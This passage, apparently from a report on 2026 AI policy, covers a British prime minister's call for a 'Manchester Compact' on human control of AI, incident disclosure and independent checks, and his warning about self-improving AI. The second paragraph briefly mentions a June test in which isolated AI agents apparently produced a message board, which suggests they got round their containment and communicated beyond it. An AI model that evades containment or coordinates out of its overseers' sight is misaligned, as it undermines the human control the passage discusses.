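Two weeks later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

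Earlier in the year, Britain's own defence planners had listed new international norms for emerging technology among the developments they considered unlikely. The compact's provisions on disclosure and independent checks address the failures of 2026 most directly. A general commitment to human control would have changed little at OpenAI, which already intended to keep its agents contained. A duty to tell victims promptly might have shortened Australia's twelve-week wait, and an outside inspector might have asked in June why a test of isolated agents had produced a message board.
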